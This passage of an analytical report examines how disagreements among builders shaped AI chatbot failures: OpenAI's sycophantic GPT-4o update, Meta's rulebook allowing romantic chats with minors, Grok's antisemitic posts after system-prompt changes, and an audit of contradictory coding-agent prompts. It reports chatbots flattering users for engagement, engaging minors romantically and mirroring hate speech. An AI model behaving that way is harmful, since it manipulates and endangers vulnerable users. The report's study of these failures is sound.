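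OpenAI and its employees agree that some testers had doubts about the update and that the company launched it anyway. They disagree about how clear the testers' warning was.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Employees to the Times, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | The model "felt" slightly off; some were more concerned about its tone and style | HH validated users with over-the-top language and tried to prolong conversations |
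| Whether they named flattery as the problem | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while | Model Behavior created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it |
| Why OpenAI launched | Good evaluations and positive signals from test users | Performance measures outweighed Model Behavior's judgement |
| What went wrong in training | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |

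Both accounts of the warning could be literally true. Staff might have discussed flattery in a Slack channel without anyone recording it as a finding of the hands-on tests. "Tone and style" may also be a mild way to describe the same complaint, since flattery is partly a matter of tone.

Both sides have a stake in their accounts. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing mistake to its customers, and ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse than ignoring a precise one. The employees spoke months later, when families had begun suing the company, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Still, three employees described the channel to the Times, and its dated record could prove them wrong.

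If testers only felt that something was off, OpenAI ignored a vague signal, as companies often do. But OpenAI knowingly released a model that broke its own written rule if testers had identified flattery and the decision-makers knew it. OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call" but didn't say in its account who made the decision. Georgetown Law listed who made it among its open questions in July 2025.

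### Disagreement or a missing test?

The evidence of disagreement among the builders is stronger here than in Uber's case, because OpenAI admitted within a week that it had overruled testers' doubts. The staff disagreed about what counts as success, though nobody appears to have argued that ChatGPT should flatter people. The product team took a user's return as a sign that ChatGPT had been useful, while the Model Behavior team cared about how the chatbot had treated that user.

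The interest in usage shaped the A/B tests and the measure of return rates, while the idea of a candid assistant shaped the Model Spec and the vibe checks. The new reward signal is harder to assign to one view, because someone who cared only about honest, accurate answers could also have supported it as a way to catch bad replies.

The thumbs signal and the Model Spec conflicted when the user didn't want to hear the honest answer. Both favour a correct reply when someone asks for a working line of code, but when someone asks whether their business plan is brilliant, the thumbs signal may favour praise where the Model Spec favours honesty. OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where this conflict is common.

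A simpler explanation is that OpenAI lacked a test for flattery. It had research projects on related behaviour, but none had become part of its launch process. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the main lesson OpenAI drew was that it urgently needed its own, and it had already begun working on one. A poor score on such a test might have persuaded people who were unmoved by a colleague's impression that the model felt wrong.

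That explanation is correct but incomplete, because a test alone might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI might well have used it only to track progress, as it mostly did with its evaluations of deception. People whose job was to judge the chatbot's character had also warned the company. It had no rule for what to do when their judgement conflicted with the A/B results, so somebody had to choose, and chose the A/B results.

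After the rollback, OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which also suggests that a lack of knowledge wasn't the only problem. Chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that the last couple of updates had been "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The company deliberately accepted some flattery to keep those improvements, though GG was presumably less flattering than HH and OpenAI was deciding in a hurry.

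GG was also flattering, so HH's new reward signal did not create the problem. People often like agreement, so models that learn from their preferences tend to become somewhat flattering even when everyone on the team wants candour. The April changes made that tendency much worse. The disagreement better explains why OpenAI released HH after its staff had noticed the flattery than why HH was flattering.

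### New checks and renewed pressure for growth

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability and honesty as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. This promise addresses the April decision most directly. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT. In July, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept any of these promises, because the company had published only general summaries.

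GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI added tests of emotional reliance and mental health to its standard safety evaluations.

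Some users found the new model cold. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals". Data of this kind had helped make GPT-4o flattering. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects and could now benefit from the higher use. One person who worked on GPT-4o remembered the increase in use as "a 'wow' bump".

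Altman may have been right, since OpenAI now had tests it had lacked in April. A company can train on user feedback safely if someone checks the result and has the power to reject it. But the memos also gave staff a reason to approve a model that people returned to more often, which made OpenAI's promise to act on testers' doubts more important and harder to keep.

### OpenAI's rules and lawsuits in late 2026

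OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. It had first tried to remove the model when GPT-5 came out, but restored access after complaints. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to switch and had preferred the older model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, gives one reason for the removal. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they had found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm.

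OpenAI's launch rules have since become stricter, mostly in response to other dangers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with a much more capable model, describes alignment evaluations that can block a model even before OpenAI's own staff use it widely. OpenAI introduced these evaluations as part of its response to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. The card also describes tests of emotional reliance among users under 18, and a rule that models should not encourage users of any age to become dependent on them.

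In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that relates its practices to new rules in California and the European Union. The framework is still based on the Preparedness Framework, which deals with the most serious risks. OpenAI made the commitment to block a launch over a model's personality in its May 2025 blog post explaining its mistake.

Courts may eventually settle who knew what. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, PBS reported. Eight more states filed suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly claim that OpenAI presented harmful products as safe. They also cite some models' flattery as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. Texas sued separately that month over similar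 safety claims, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

New York's attorney general has asked for internal documents. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that a subpoena in June covered both sycophancy and the ways OpenAI keeps people using ChatGPT. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved in such cases to seek real-world support.

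Dozens of individuals and families have reported serious harm, and a California judge agreed in February to consolidate 13 of their lawsuits. HH could have caused little of this harm, because it was available for only about four days. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and described the chatbot as overly agreeable throughout the spring and summer of 2025.

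Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI after the suicide of her daughter Alice, who had confided in GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) explains the model's behaviour very differently from OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic so that people would keep using it, and that the chatbot "performed exactly as OpenAI intended". The published evidence supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI wanted people to come back, trained the model partly on what they liked, and released HH despite its testers' doubts. To show that OpenAI wanted the flattery itself, the plaintiffs would need internal records such as the Slack channel or the notes of the launch decision.

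## Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to minors, 2024 to 2026

Meta's staff disagreed about whether to offer teenagers a romantic chatbot at all, whereas OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether people returning to ChatGPT showed that it was good for them. The disagreement at Meta is easier to date because employees had part of it in writing in early 2024, about a year before journalists reported on how the chatbots behaved.

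In early 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released *AI companions*, chatbots that play a character and keep the user company. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms, and later used the lawsuit to obtain internal emails and messages about the companions. Some of these messages and emails became public in a court filing on 26 January 2026.

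### Who wanted what in early 2024

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes messages in which some safety staff objected to building companions for romantic and sexual conversation. Their main concern was romance between adults and minors. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that offering romantic companions aged under 18 to adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such companions because they sexualised minors.

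Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, had a broader objection. He feared that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" Meta could have checked his prediction about use against its own data, but no data could settle what the product's purpose should be.

The views of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, appear only in other people's accounts. In February an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach as one of choice and non-censorship.

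In March two employees discussed controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. One wrote that staff had pushed hard for the controls, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". They also mentioned work on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

| Issue | Staff who wanted limits | Generative AI leadership | Zuckerberg, as others reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' romances with characters under 18 | Block them | No view reported | Block them |
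| Sexual conversation with teenagers | Clegg thought it unwise | No view reported | Block it if "explicit", at least for younger teenagers |
| Parental controls to turn chatbots off | Add them | Opposed them, citing Zuckerberg | Rejected them |
| Overall strictness | Stricter rules | No view reported | Looser than proposed, with racier conversation for adults |

The safety staff and Zuckerberg apparently agreed on the first issue. On the second, the reported instruction didn't settle what a companion should do when a 17-year-old wants an explicit conversation, or when a 14-year-old wants a romance that never becomes explicit.

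Meta intended teenagers to use its AI products from the start. In September 2023, Senator Edward Markey asked the company to keep minors away from its chatbots. Meta replied the next month that it was "imperative" to take feedback from teenagers as well as adults and to build models on their data, according to a letter from Markey (2025).

The filing's documents include no message written by Zuckerberg. The evidence on parental controls is especially indirect because it comes from an employee reporting what the generative AI leaders had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Managers also have a reason to invoke the chief executive when they want to end an argument. Still, the meeting summary, written at the time, supports the same conclusion.

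### The Content Risk Standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The report, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, describes a document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's generative AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

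The Standards relied largely on examples, sorting sample replies and images into acceptable and unacceptable, often with fine distinctions. A chatbot could produce a picture of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not one of him attacking her with it. It could write a false claim about a public figure if it added that the claim was untrue.

The rules on children permitted romantic or sensual conversation with a child and some compliments on a child's appearance, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

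Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. Two people could have read both those policies and the Standards and honestly reported no contradiction, because the boundary depended on the word "sexualised", and a reader could argue that a conversation can be romantic without being sexualised. Few parents would accept that distinction, and Meta didn't defend it. Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed.

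### Signatures from several departments

Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff approved the rules, but each department may have done so only because it found nothing to object to within its own job. A lawyer can approve a passage because it breaks no law, and an engineer because graders can apply it consistently, without either agreeing that a chatbot should flirt with a 14-year-old.

The Standards stated that they didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies, so an approver could read "acceptable" as the outer limit of what Meta would tolerate. A contractor who has to pass or fail a reply will read the same word as an instruction to pass it. The two then use the same document for different purposes, and meetings between departments might not expose the difference.

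The document's length probably made matters worse, because a reviewer of 200 pages of examples can check the passages closest to their own field and trust colleagues with the rest. It isn't public whether Sinha or Davis reviewed the passages on children, or whether the approvers compared them with Meta's other policies. Markey asked Meta how it had approved the document and how staff added examples to it. A record of who approved each passage and why would have been more informative than a list of departments on the cover.

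The housing department could make the same mistake if its lawyers read only the chapter on legal advice before approving a 200-page chatbot manual. They may miss an example on page 140, under "Letters from landlords", that explains an eviction notice.

### From a rulebook to a model's replies

Meta has not explained in detail how it used the Standards in training. A rulebook of this kind usually affects a model in several ways:

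1. Contractors write sample conversations that follow the rules, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Graders mark the model's own replies, or choose the better of two, using the same rules.
3. A reward signal learns to predict those grades, and further training makes highly graded replies more likely.
4. Testers use the rules to decide whether the finished model has failed.

Testing won't catch an unwanted example in the rulebook, because a tester who follows the rulebook will pass a reply that matches the example. Markey asked whether Meta's *red teams*, the people who try to provoke harmful behaviour before release, had used the Standards. If they had, a clean result would have shown that the model complied with the Standards, but not with Meta's other policies.

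Graders who follow different rulebooks give conflicting grades. Suppose a user who has given an age of 15 asks a companion chatbot to act as a romantic partner, and graders must choose between a reply that accepts and one that kindly declines. Graders with the permissive rulebook may choose either, and they choose the acceptance 80% of the time because it is livelier. Graders with the strict rulebook always choose the refusal.

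Let *p* be the share of all comparisons in which graders prefer acceptance. In a common training method, the reward signal learns to score acceptance higher than refusal by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is negative when most graders prefer refusal. If the model was equally likely to write either reply beforehand, its odds of accepting afterwards are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, where *k* is how strongly the training follows the signal. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is standard:

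| Comparisons made with the permissive rulebook | Graders prefer acceptance (*p*) | Model accepts, *k* = 1 | Model accepts, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| 75% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 94% |

Stronger training amplifies the preference of most graders, whether or not it matches the rulebook the company intended. With an even split, the company gets a chatbot that accepts a 15-year-old's request 31% or 40% of the time, which nobody asked for. To outsiders, this would look like a clear policy that the company enforces badly.

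Stone acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent. That fits the model above, but there are other possible explanations. Filters may have missed some replies, teenagers may have claimed to be adults, or user feedback may have rewarded replies that neither rulebook favoured. Only the grading records could show how much the permissive passages contributed.

### Errors, hypotheticals and selected documents

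Meta gave two explanations for the passages. Stone told Reuters that they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. A representative told Engadget that they were hypotheticals rather than actual policy (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*).

The second explanation is weak because examples in a grading manual are always hypothetical, and graders still apply them to real replies. In practice the examples serve as the policy, since a contractor with hundreds of replies to mark will look for the closest example rather than work out an answer from a general principle.

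The first explanation is more plausible, because mistakes get into long documents. But the passages had passed review by several departments, and the separate limit for children under 13 suggests that somebody had thought about where to draw the line. Meta, by its own account, removed the passages only after Reuters sent it questions. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Shelby Knox of the campaign group ParentsTogether Action said they were "not an oversight" but part of a system designed to normalise such interactions. Her claim goes further than the evidence, because careful drafting shows that the author meant the passage, but not that the approvers noticed it or that the company wanted the result.

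Stone, speaking for Meta, accused the New Mexico attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" in the filing. He argued that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit companions from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage companions for romance.

Stone had a point on both counts. A state that is suing a company will choose the messages that help its case, and the February message does record limits that Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. However, Meta also influenced what the public could see. Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that the state accused Meta of failing to hand over all its chatbot records, and that Meta's lawyers considered them irrelevant to the case. The limits Stone described are also compatible with the other messages, because Zuckerberg could have opposed explicit conversations with younger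 teenagers while rejecting parental controls and wanting looser rules overall.

### A decision by leadership or an unsettled argument

The people building Meta's chatbots clearly disagreed. The messages that show this are better evidence than the anonymous interviews about Uber's test car, because they predate the public reports by a year or more and come from named senior staff as well as unnamed employees.

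It is less clear that each side's view went into a separate artefact. On parental controls, one side won and Meta released the companions without them. No other part of the product reflected the losing view, so it couldn't cause a conflict later. The Standards differed from the policies Stone cited, but nobody outside Meta knows who wrote the permissive passages or whether Sinha and Davis had shaped the stricter policies, so matching the two documents to the two sides of the 2024 argument would be a guess.

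The documents conflicted when a minor wanted a romantic conversation. If Clegg was right about how teenagers would use the companions, this edge case was close to the product's ordinary use.

That conflict may explain only some of the chatbots' behaviour. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that companions engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, sometimes as sexualised underage characters. The romantic conversations match what the Standards allowed. The most graphic role-play went beyond the passages that Reuters reported, so weak filters or a model that exceeded its limits must explain part of it. Zuckerberg and the safety staff had reportedly both wanted to stop adults from having romances with underage characters, so the appearance of such characters a year later looks more like a failure to carry out an agreed rule than a disagreement about it.

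The published evidence points mainly to a decision by leadership. Safety staff objected, but someone with more authority chose looser rules and no parental controls, and Meta released the product that way. A better procedure for finding disagreements would have changed little, because the people making the decision already knew about this one.

But the decision to be "less restrictive than proposed" gave rule-writers only a general direction. It didn't settle how a chatbot should respond to a 15-year-old who asks for a romance. Somebody had to write examples for such cases, and Meta disowned the resulting rulebook as soon as outsiders read it. When a chief executive settles an argument in general terms, people who never heard the objections can end up deciding the hardest cases.

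### Teenagers lose access

In October 2025 Meta announced the kind of control its staff had sought the year before. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang (2025) said parents would be able to turn off teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters and learn more about how teens used AI. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta's general AI assistant (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*).

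On 23 January 2026, before those controls arrived, Meta said that within weeks it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters on all its platforms until a new version was ready, according to Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*. Sophie Vogel, a spokesperson, said Meta was already redesigning the characters for everyone and didn't want to build parental controls twice, as Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* reports.

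The announcement came three days before the internal messages became public and ten days before the trial began. The lawsuit may have influenced the timing, but Vogel's reason also makes sense, and nothing public shows which mattered more. Meta could have removed teenagers' access to companions in 2023, when Markey first asked, because that required a product decision and not a perfectly behaved model.

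### What the jury and the judge decided

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) reports that jurors agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly taken advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. The state's lawyers had suggested the penalties could reach billions, according to Fortune (2026).

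The verdict provides very little information about chatbots. The judge told jurors to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or wouldn't have used it if Meta had. Jurors didn't have to decide whether the Standards were lawful, who had approved them, or whether Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* mentions evidence that employees had repeatedly warned Meta about dangers to children, but those warnings were about its social media platforms in general.

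The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then held a second trial without a jury in May. The state argued that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. Biedscheid agreed on 6 August, in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, about three-quarters of it for treatment, and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for young people.

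This time the ruling covered chatbots. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions. Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Adults there may not use a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor.

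The rule for adults closely resembles what Sinha and Davis wanted in January 2024. The rule for minors is stricter than the limit Zuckerberg reportedly supported, because it covers 17-year-olds and romance that isn't explicit. Biedscheid did not order Meta to let parents turn the chatbots off.

He also rejected Meta's "exasperated surprise", as he called it, that adolescents and others weren't using the chatbots as instructed. The company had spent much of both trials showing that teenagers often got around its age checks and other safety tools. Biedscheid concluded that harmful use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Clegg had made a similar prediction inside Meta. A builder can't assume that users will follow instructions when its own evidence shows that many won't.

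The judgment doesn't discuss the Standards or the 2024 messages, so it doesn't explain why Meta's rules contradicted each other. But a grader who applies it no longer has to decide whether a romantic reply to a minor is also sexualised.

Compliance will be harder to judge. The order requires Meta to prevent every such conversation, which no language model can guarantee, and Meta must first work out which users are under 18. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an outside monitor. Meta must instead report its progress twice a year, and the state can return to court if it thinks the company has fallen short.

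The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta to make the changes (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta has said it will appeal.

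## Contradictory system prompts: Grok and three coding agents

Meta's rulebook affected its chatbots mainly through training, but a system prompt takes effect with the next reply, so a bad line in it can do harm within hours. This happened in July 2025 with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people publicly on the social network X.

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without being asked, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised three days later in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

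### Sixteen hours of old instructions

xAI says that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, it updated code that affects how Grok interprets posts on X. The update brought in a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones developers have marked as no longer for use. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

xAI blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another required it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

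On most posts these lines do little harm, as when Grok answers a joke about football with another joke. But in a thread full of hate speech, matching the tone means producing more hate speech, and such threads were bound to appear on a large social network. xAI said the lines made Grok ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to be engaging, and that the instruction about tone led it to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

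xAI found the lines by *ablation*, which means removing part of a system, running it again on the same inputs and checking whether the fault disappears. Suppose Grok gives an extremist reply to 40 of 100 saved posts with every instruction in place, and to only five without the line about tone. That line then helped cause most of the bad replies. (These numbers are invented, because xAI's explanation gives none.)

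However, removing lines one at a time can miss a cause. If the line about tone and the line about engagement can each produce the fault alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both look harmless. Keeping or removing each of three suspect lines gives eight combinations, and engineers have to test several of these combinations to find such an overlap. xAI may have done this, since it said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments".

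The ablations are more direct evidence of cause than investigators had for Uber's car or Tessa, because xAI could reproduce the fault and switch it off. But the evidence comes from xAI, which had to explain the fault. *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* reports that xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That is only partly convincing, because a model more inclined to refuse might have resisted the same three lines. Musk had complained on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

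### xAI's repeated edits

xAI called the episode an isolated incident, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. But the company had been changing Grok's instructions for months, and kept doing so afterwards:

| Date (2025) | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| May | An employee acting alone adds a warning about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa; Grok repeats the claim in public and xAI disables the instruction |
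| 6 or 7 July | New lines have Grok treat subjective views from the media as biased, and not avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it can support |
| 7 to 8 July | The deprecated instructions return for 16 hours |
| 11 July | New lines have Grok act more independently and not "blindly trust" mainstream media |
| 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

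Most of this record comes from a New York Times analysis, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises. The reporters ran Grok with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates and asked each version the same 41 political questions. By 11 July, the changes to the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

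The Decoder links the Hitler posts to the new "politically incorrect" line, but xAI blamed the old lines. Both sets of instructions encouraged Grok to offend people, and xAI introduced them within about a day of each other. Outsiders can't separate their effects without the exact instructions Grok received that night.

The evidence that xAI's staff disagreed about Grok's purpose is weak. In June Musk publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, but he was complaining about the product, not arguing with a colleague. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, found it unclear whether Musk was behind the July changes. The employee who edited the prompt in May evidently wanted something the company didn't, but that edit was about another subject. None of these accounts quotes anyone at xAI who objected to the three lines.

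The instructions conflicted with Grok's stated values, and the conflict probably caused the posts. But one person could have written both without noticing the conflict. The word "deprecated" also suggests that somebody had retired the instructions and an update restored them by accident. The housing department would be in the same position if an engineer restored last year's prompt from a backup.

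Deliberate choice explains some of the rest. A company that brings back a "politically incorrect" prompt one week after such an incident presumably wants a provocative chatbot and accepts some risk of offence, even if it never wanted the chatbot to praise Hitler.

### An audit of three coding agents

xAI started from bad replies and worked back to the prompt. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, worked in the other direction, looking for conflicts in the text of three system prompts. They belong to *coding agents*, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands.

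| Agent | Company | Lines in the prompt | Where Mason got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 1,490 | The published software package |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | 298 | Public source code |
| Gemini CLI | Google | 245 | Assembled from public source code, with every optional section switched on |

For Claude Code, the audit had three steps:

1. Split the prompt into blocks, each a continuous passage. There were 56.
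2. Label each block as an order, a ban, advice or information, and record its *scope*, the tools or topics it governs.
3. Compare pairs of blocks against five rules, one of which looks for an order and a ban that cover the same thing.

Fifty-six blocks form 1,540 pairs, which is a lot to check five times over. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, though, and Mason reduced the work to between 100 and 200 relevant comparisons by skipping those whose scopes or types couldn't clash. This produced 21 conflicts:

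| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | One passage requires a tool that another forbids |
| Overlap | 13 | Three passages, each worded differently, require the agent to read a file before editing it |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Advice to run steps in parallel sits beside a workflow with a fixed order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | A planning mode restricts the editing tools, while another rule bans working on files from the command line |

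Most of these are conflicts only in a loose sense, because the 13 overlaps mostly repeat a rule in slightly different words and the agent can follow every copy. They could become real conflicts later if somebody changes one copy and forgets the others.

Mason judged that a program could detect 20 of the 21 conflicts by comparing labels, without a language model. The exception was the conflict over the planning mode, because detecting it requires understanding what the agent can still do once both rules apply. But a person had supplied the labels, and much of the difficulty is in working out from ordinary English that a passage is a ban and exactly what it covers. The audit also doesn't report how many conflicts the automatic rules would miss or wrongly flag on a prompt that someone else had labelled.

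### The task list

All four direct contradictions involve TodoWrite, a tool Claude Code uses to keep a list of the steps in a job. One part of the prompt says to use it "VERY frequently" and "ALWAYS", but the instructions for two common jobs say "NEVER" to use it. Those jobs are making a *commit*, which saves a set of changes to a project's history, and opening a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to accept such changes.

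| | Passage on the task list | Passage on commits |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Order | Ban |
| Tool | TodoWrite | TodoWrite |
| Scope | All work | Commits |

A program can find this contradiction from the table alone, because the instructions concern the same tool, their types are opposite, and all work includes commits. The contradiction arises whenever a programmer asks for a commit, which happens all the time. It is also easy to fix by writing "Use the task list for everything except commits and pull requests."

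Most people would probably have read the specific ban as an exception to the general order already. So the contradiction may be careless wording rather than a dispute about how the agent should work.

Mason concludes that the passages were evidently written by different teams or at different times, and cites *Conway's law*, which says that a system's structure tends to mirror the organisation that built it. Mason inferred this from the text and, unlike the researchers who interviewed people about how they write prompts, didn't ask the people who wrote it. The ban could even be evidence against the conclusion. Whoever wrote it may have known the general rule well, since there is little reason to forbid a tool during commits unless one knows that the agent would otherwise use it.

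Anthropic does describe something similar among its customers. Programmers can add their own instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* warns that in a shared project "every team appends its own instructions and nothing gets deleted". That makes Mason's account of the system prompt plausible, but it isn't evidence of how Anthropic's own staff work. Of the four questions, the audit answers only the third. It shows that the instructions conflict, but not who wanted what or whether any user suffered.

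### Codex and Gemini

Mason labelled blocks by hand only for Claude Code. For all three products, a series of language models read the prompt and noted anything interesting, each instructed not to repeat earlier findings. They produced 116 observations about Claude Code, 15 about Codex CLI and 21 about Gemini CLI, for about 27 cents in total.

These numbers are weak evidence about which prompt is best, because ten models read Claude Code's prompt, while only two read Codex's and three read Gemini's. In October 2026 Mason also corrected the paper's account of how reliable the observations were. The first version had named human review and agreement between models as safeguards. But nobody had recorded a verdict on each observation, and the models couldn't confirm one another's findings because they were not allowed to repeat them. The share of false alarms among the 152 is therefore unknown.

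Readers can check some observations against the text of the prompts. Gemini CLI lets users save preferences. When a conversation grows too long, the model follows separate instructions to summarise it in a fixed format, and the summary becomes the agent's only memory. The format has no place for saved preferences, so Mason concluded that they would be lost. Each part works as designed, and no sentence in the prompts contradicts another. In January 2026 Google fixed a different fault in the summarising process but left the format unchanged.

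Gemini's prompt also requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool use, but another rule calls for fewer than three lines of output and forbids mechanical narration of tool use. Codex's prompt, the simplest of the three, has milder problems, such as confusion over whether the agent is "GPT-5.2" or "Codex CLI". All three prompts tell the agent to keep going until the task is finished and also to ask when something is unclear. A programmer would want both, but choosing when the agent should stop and ask is part of deciding what it is for.

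The audit covers prompts from February 2026, and they change quickly. By March a newer version of Claude Code had moved many of its tool descriptions out of the prompt and divided the rest into sections.

### Contradictions that matter and contradictions that don't

A contradiction in a system prompt may not affect what an agent does. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, tested this by giving four language models the same 56 blocks, in English and in three machine translations. Mason then ran 22 tests of whether the models followed particular instructions, such as keeping the task list out of commits.

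With the English prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed every time, even though the prompt still included the order to use the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time. With the Mandarin prompt, Haiku failed every time too. Mason then rewrote the ban as a plain statement of fact, beginning "Disabled: TodoWrite", and Haiku passed in Mandarin as well, but the change didn't help Gemini.

So the same contradiction can be harmless with one model and cause constant failures with another. This matters for buyers that rent their model, such as the housing department. If the supplier replaces the model, an old conflict in the city's prompt could start to affect tenants even though nobody at the city has changed the prompt.

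Mason also removed blocks one at a time, as xAI did with Grok. Removing a repeated instruction about the task list made Haiku follow the whole prompt less well in English but slightly better in Spanish, so repetition is not always a fault that a team should fix. The experiments were small, with three trials per test. In some tests the models graded their own answers, and no native speakers checked the translations.

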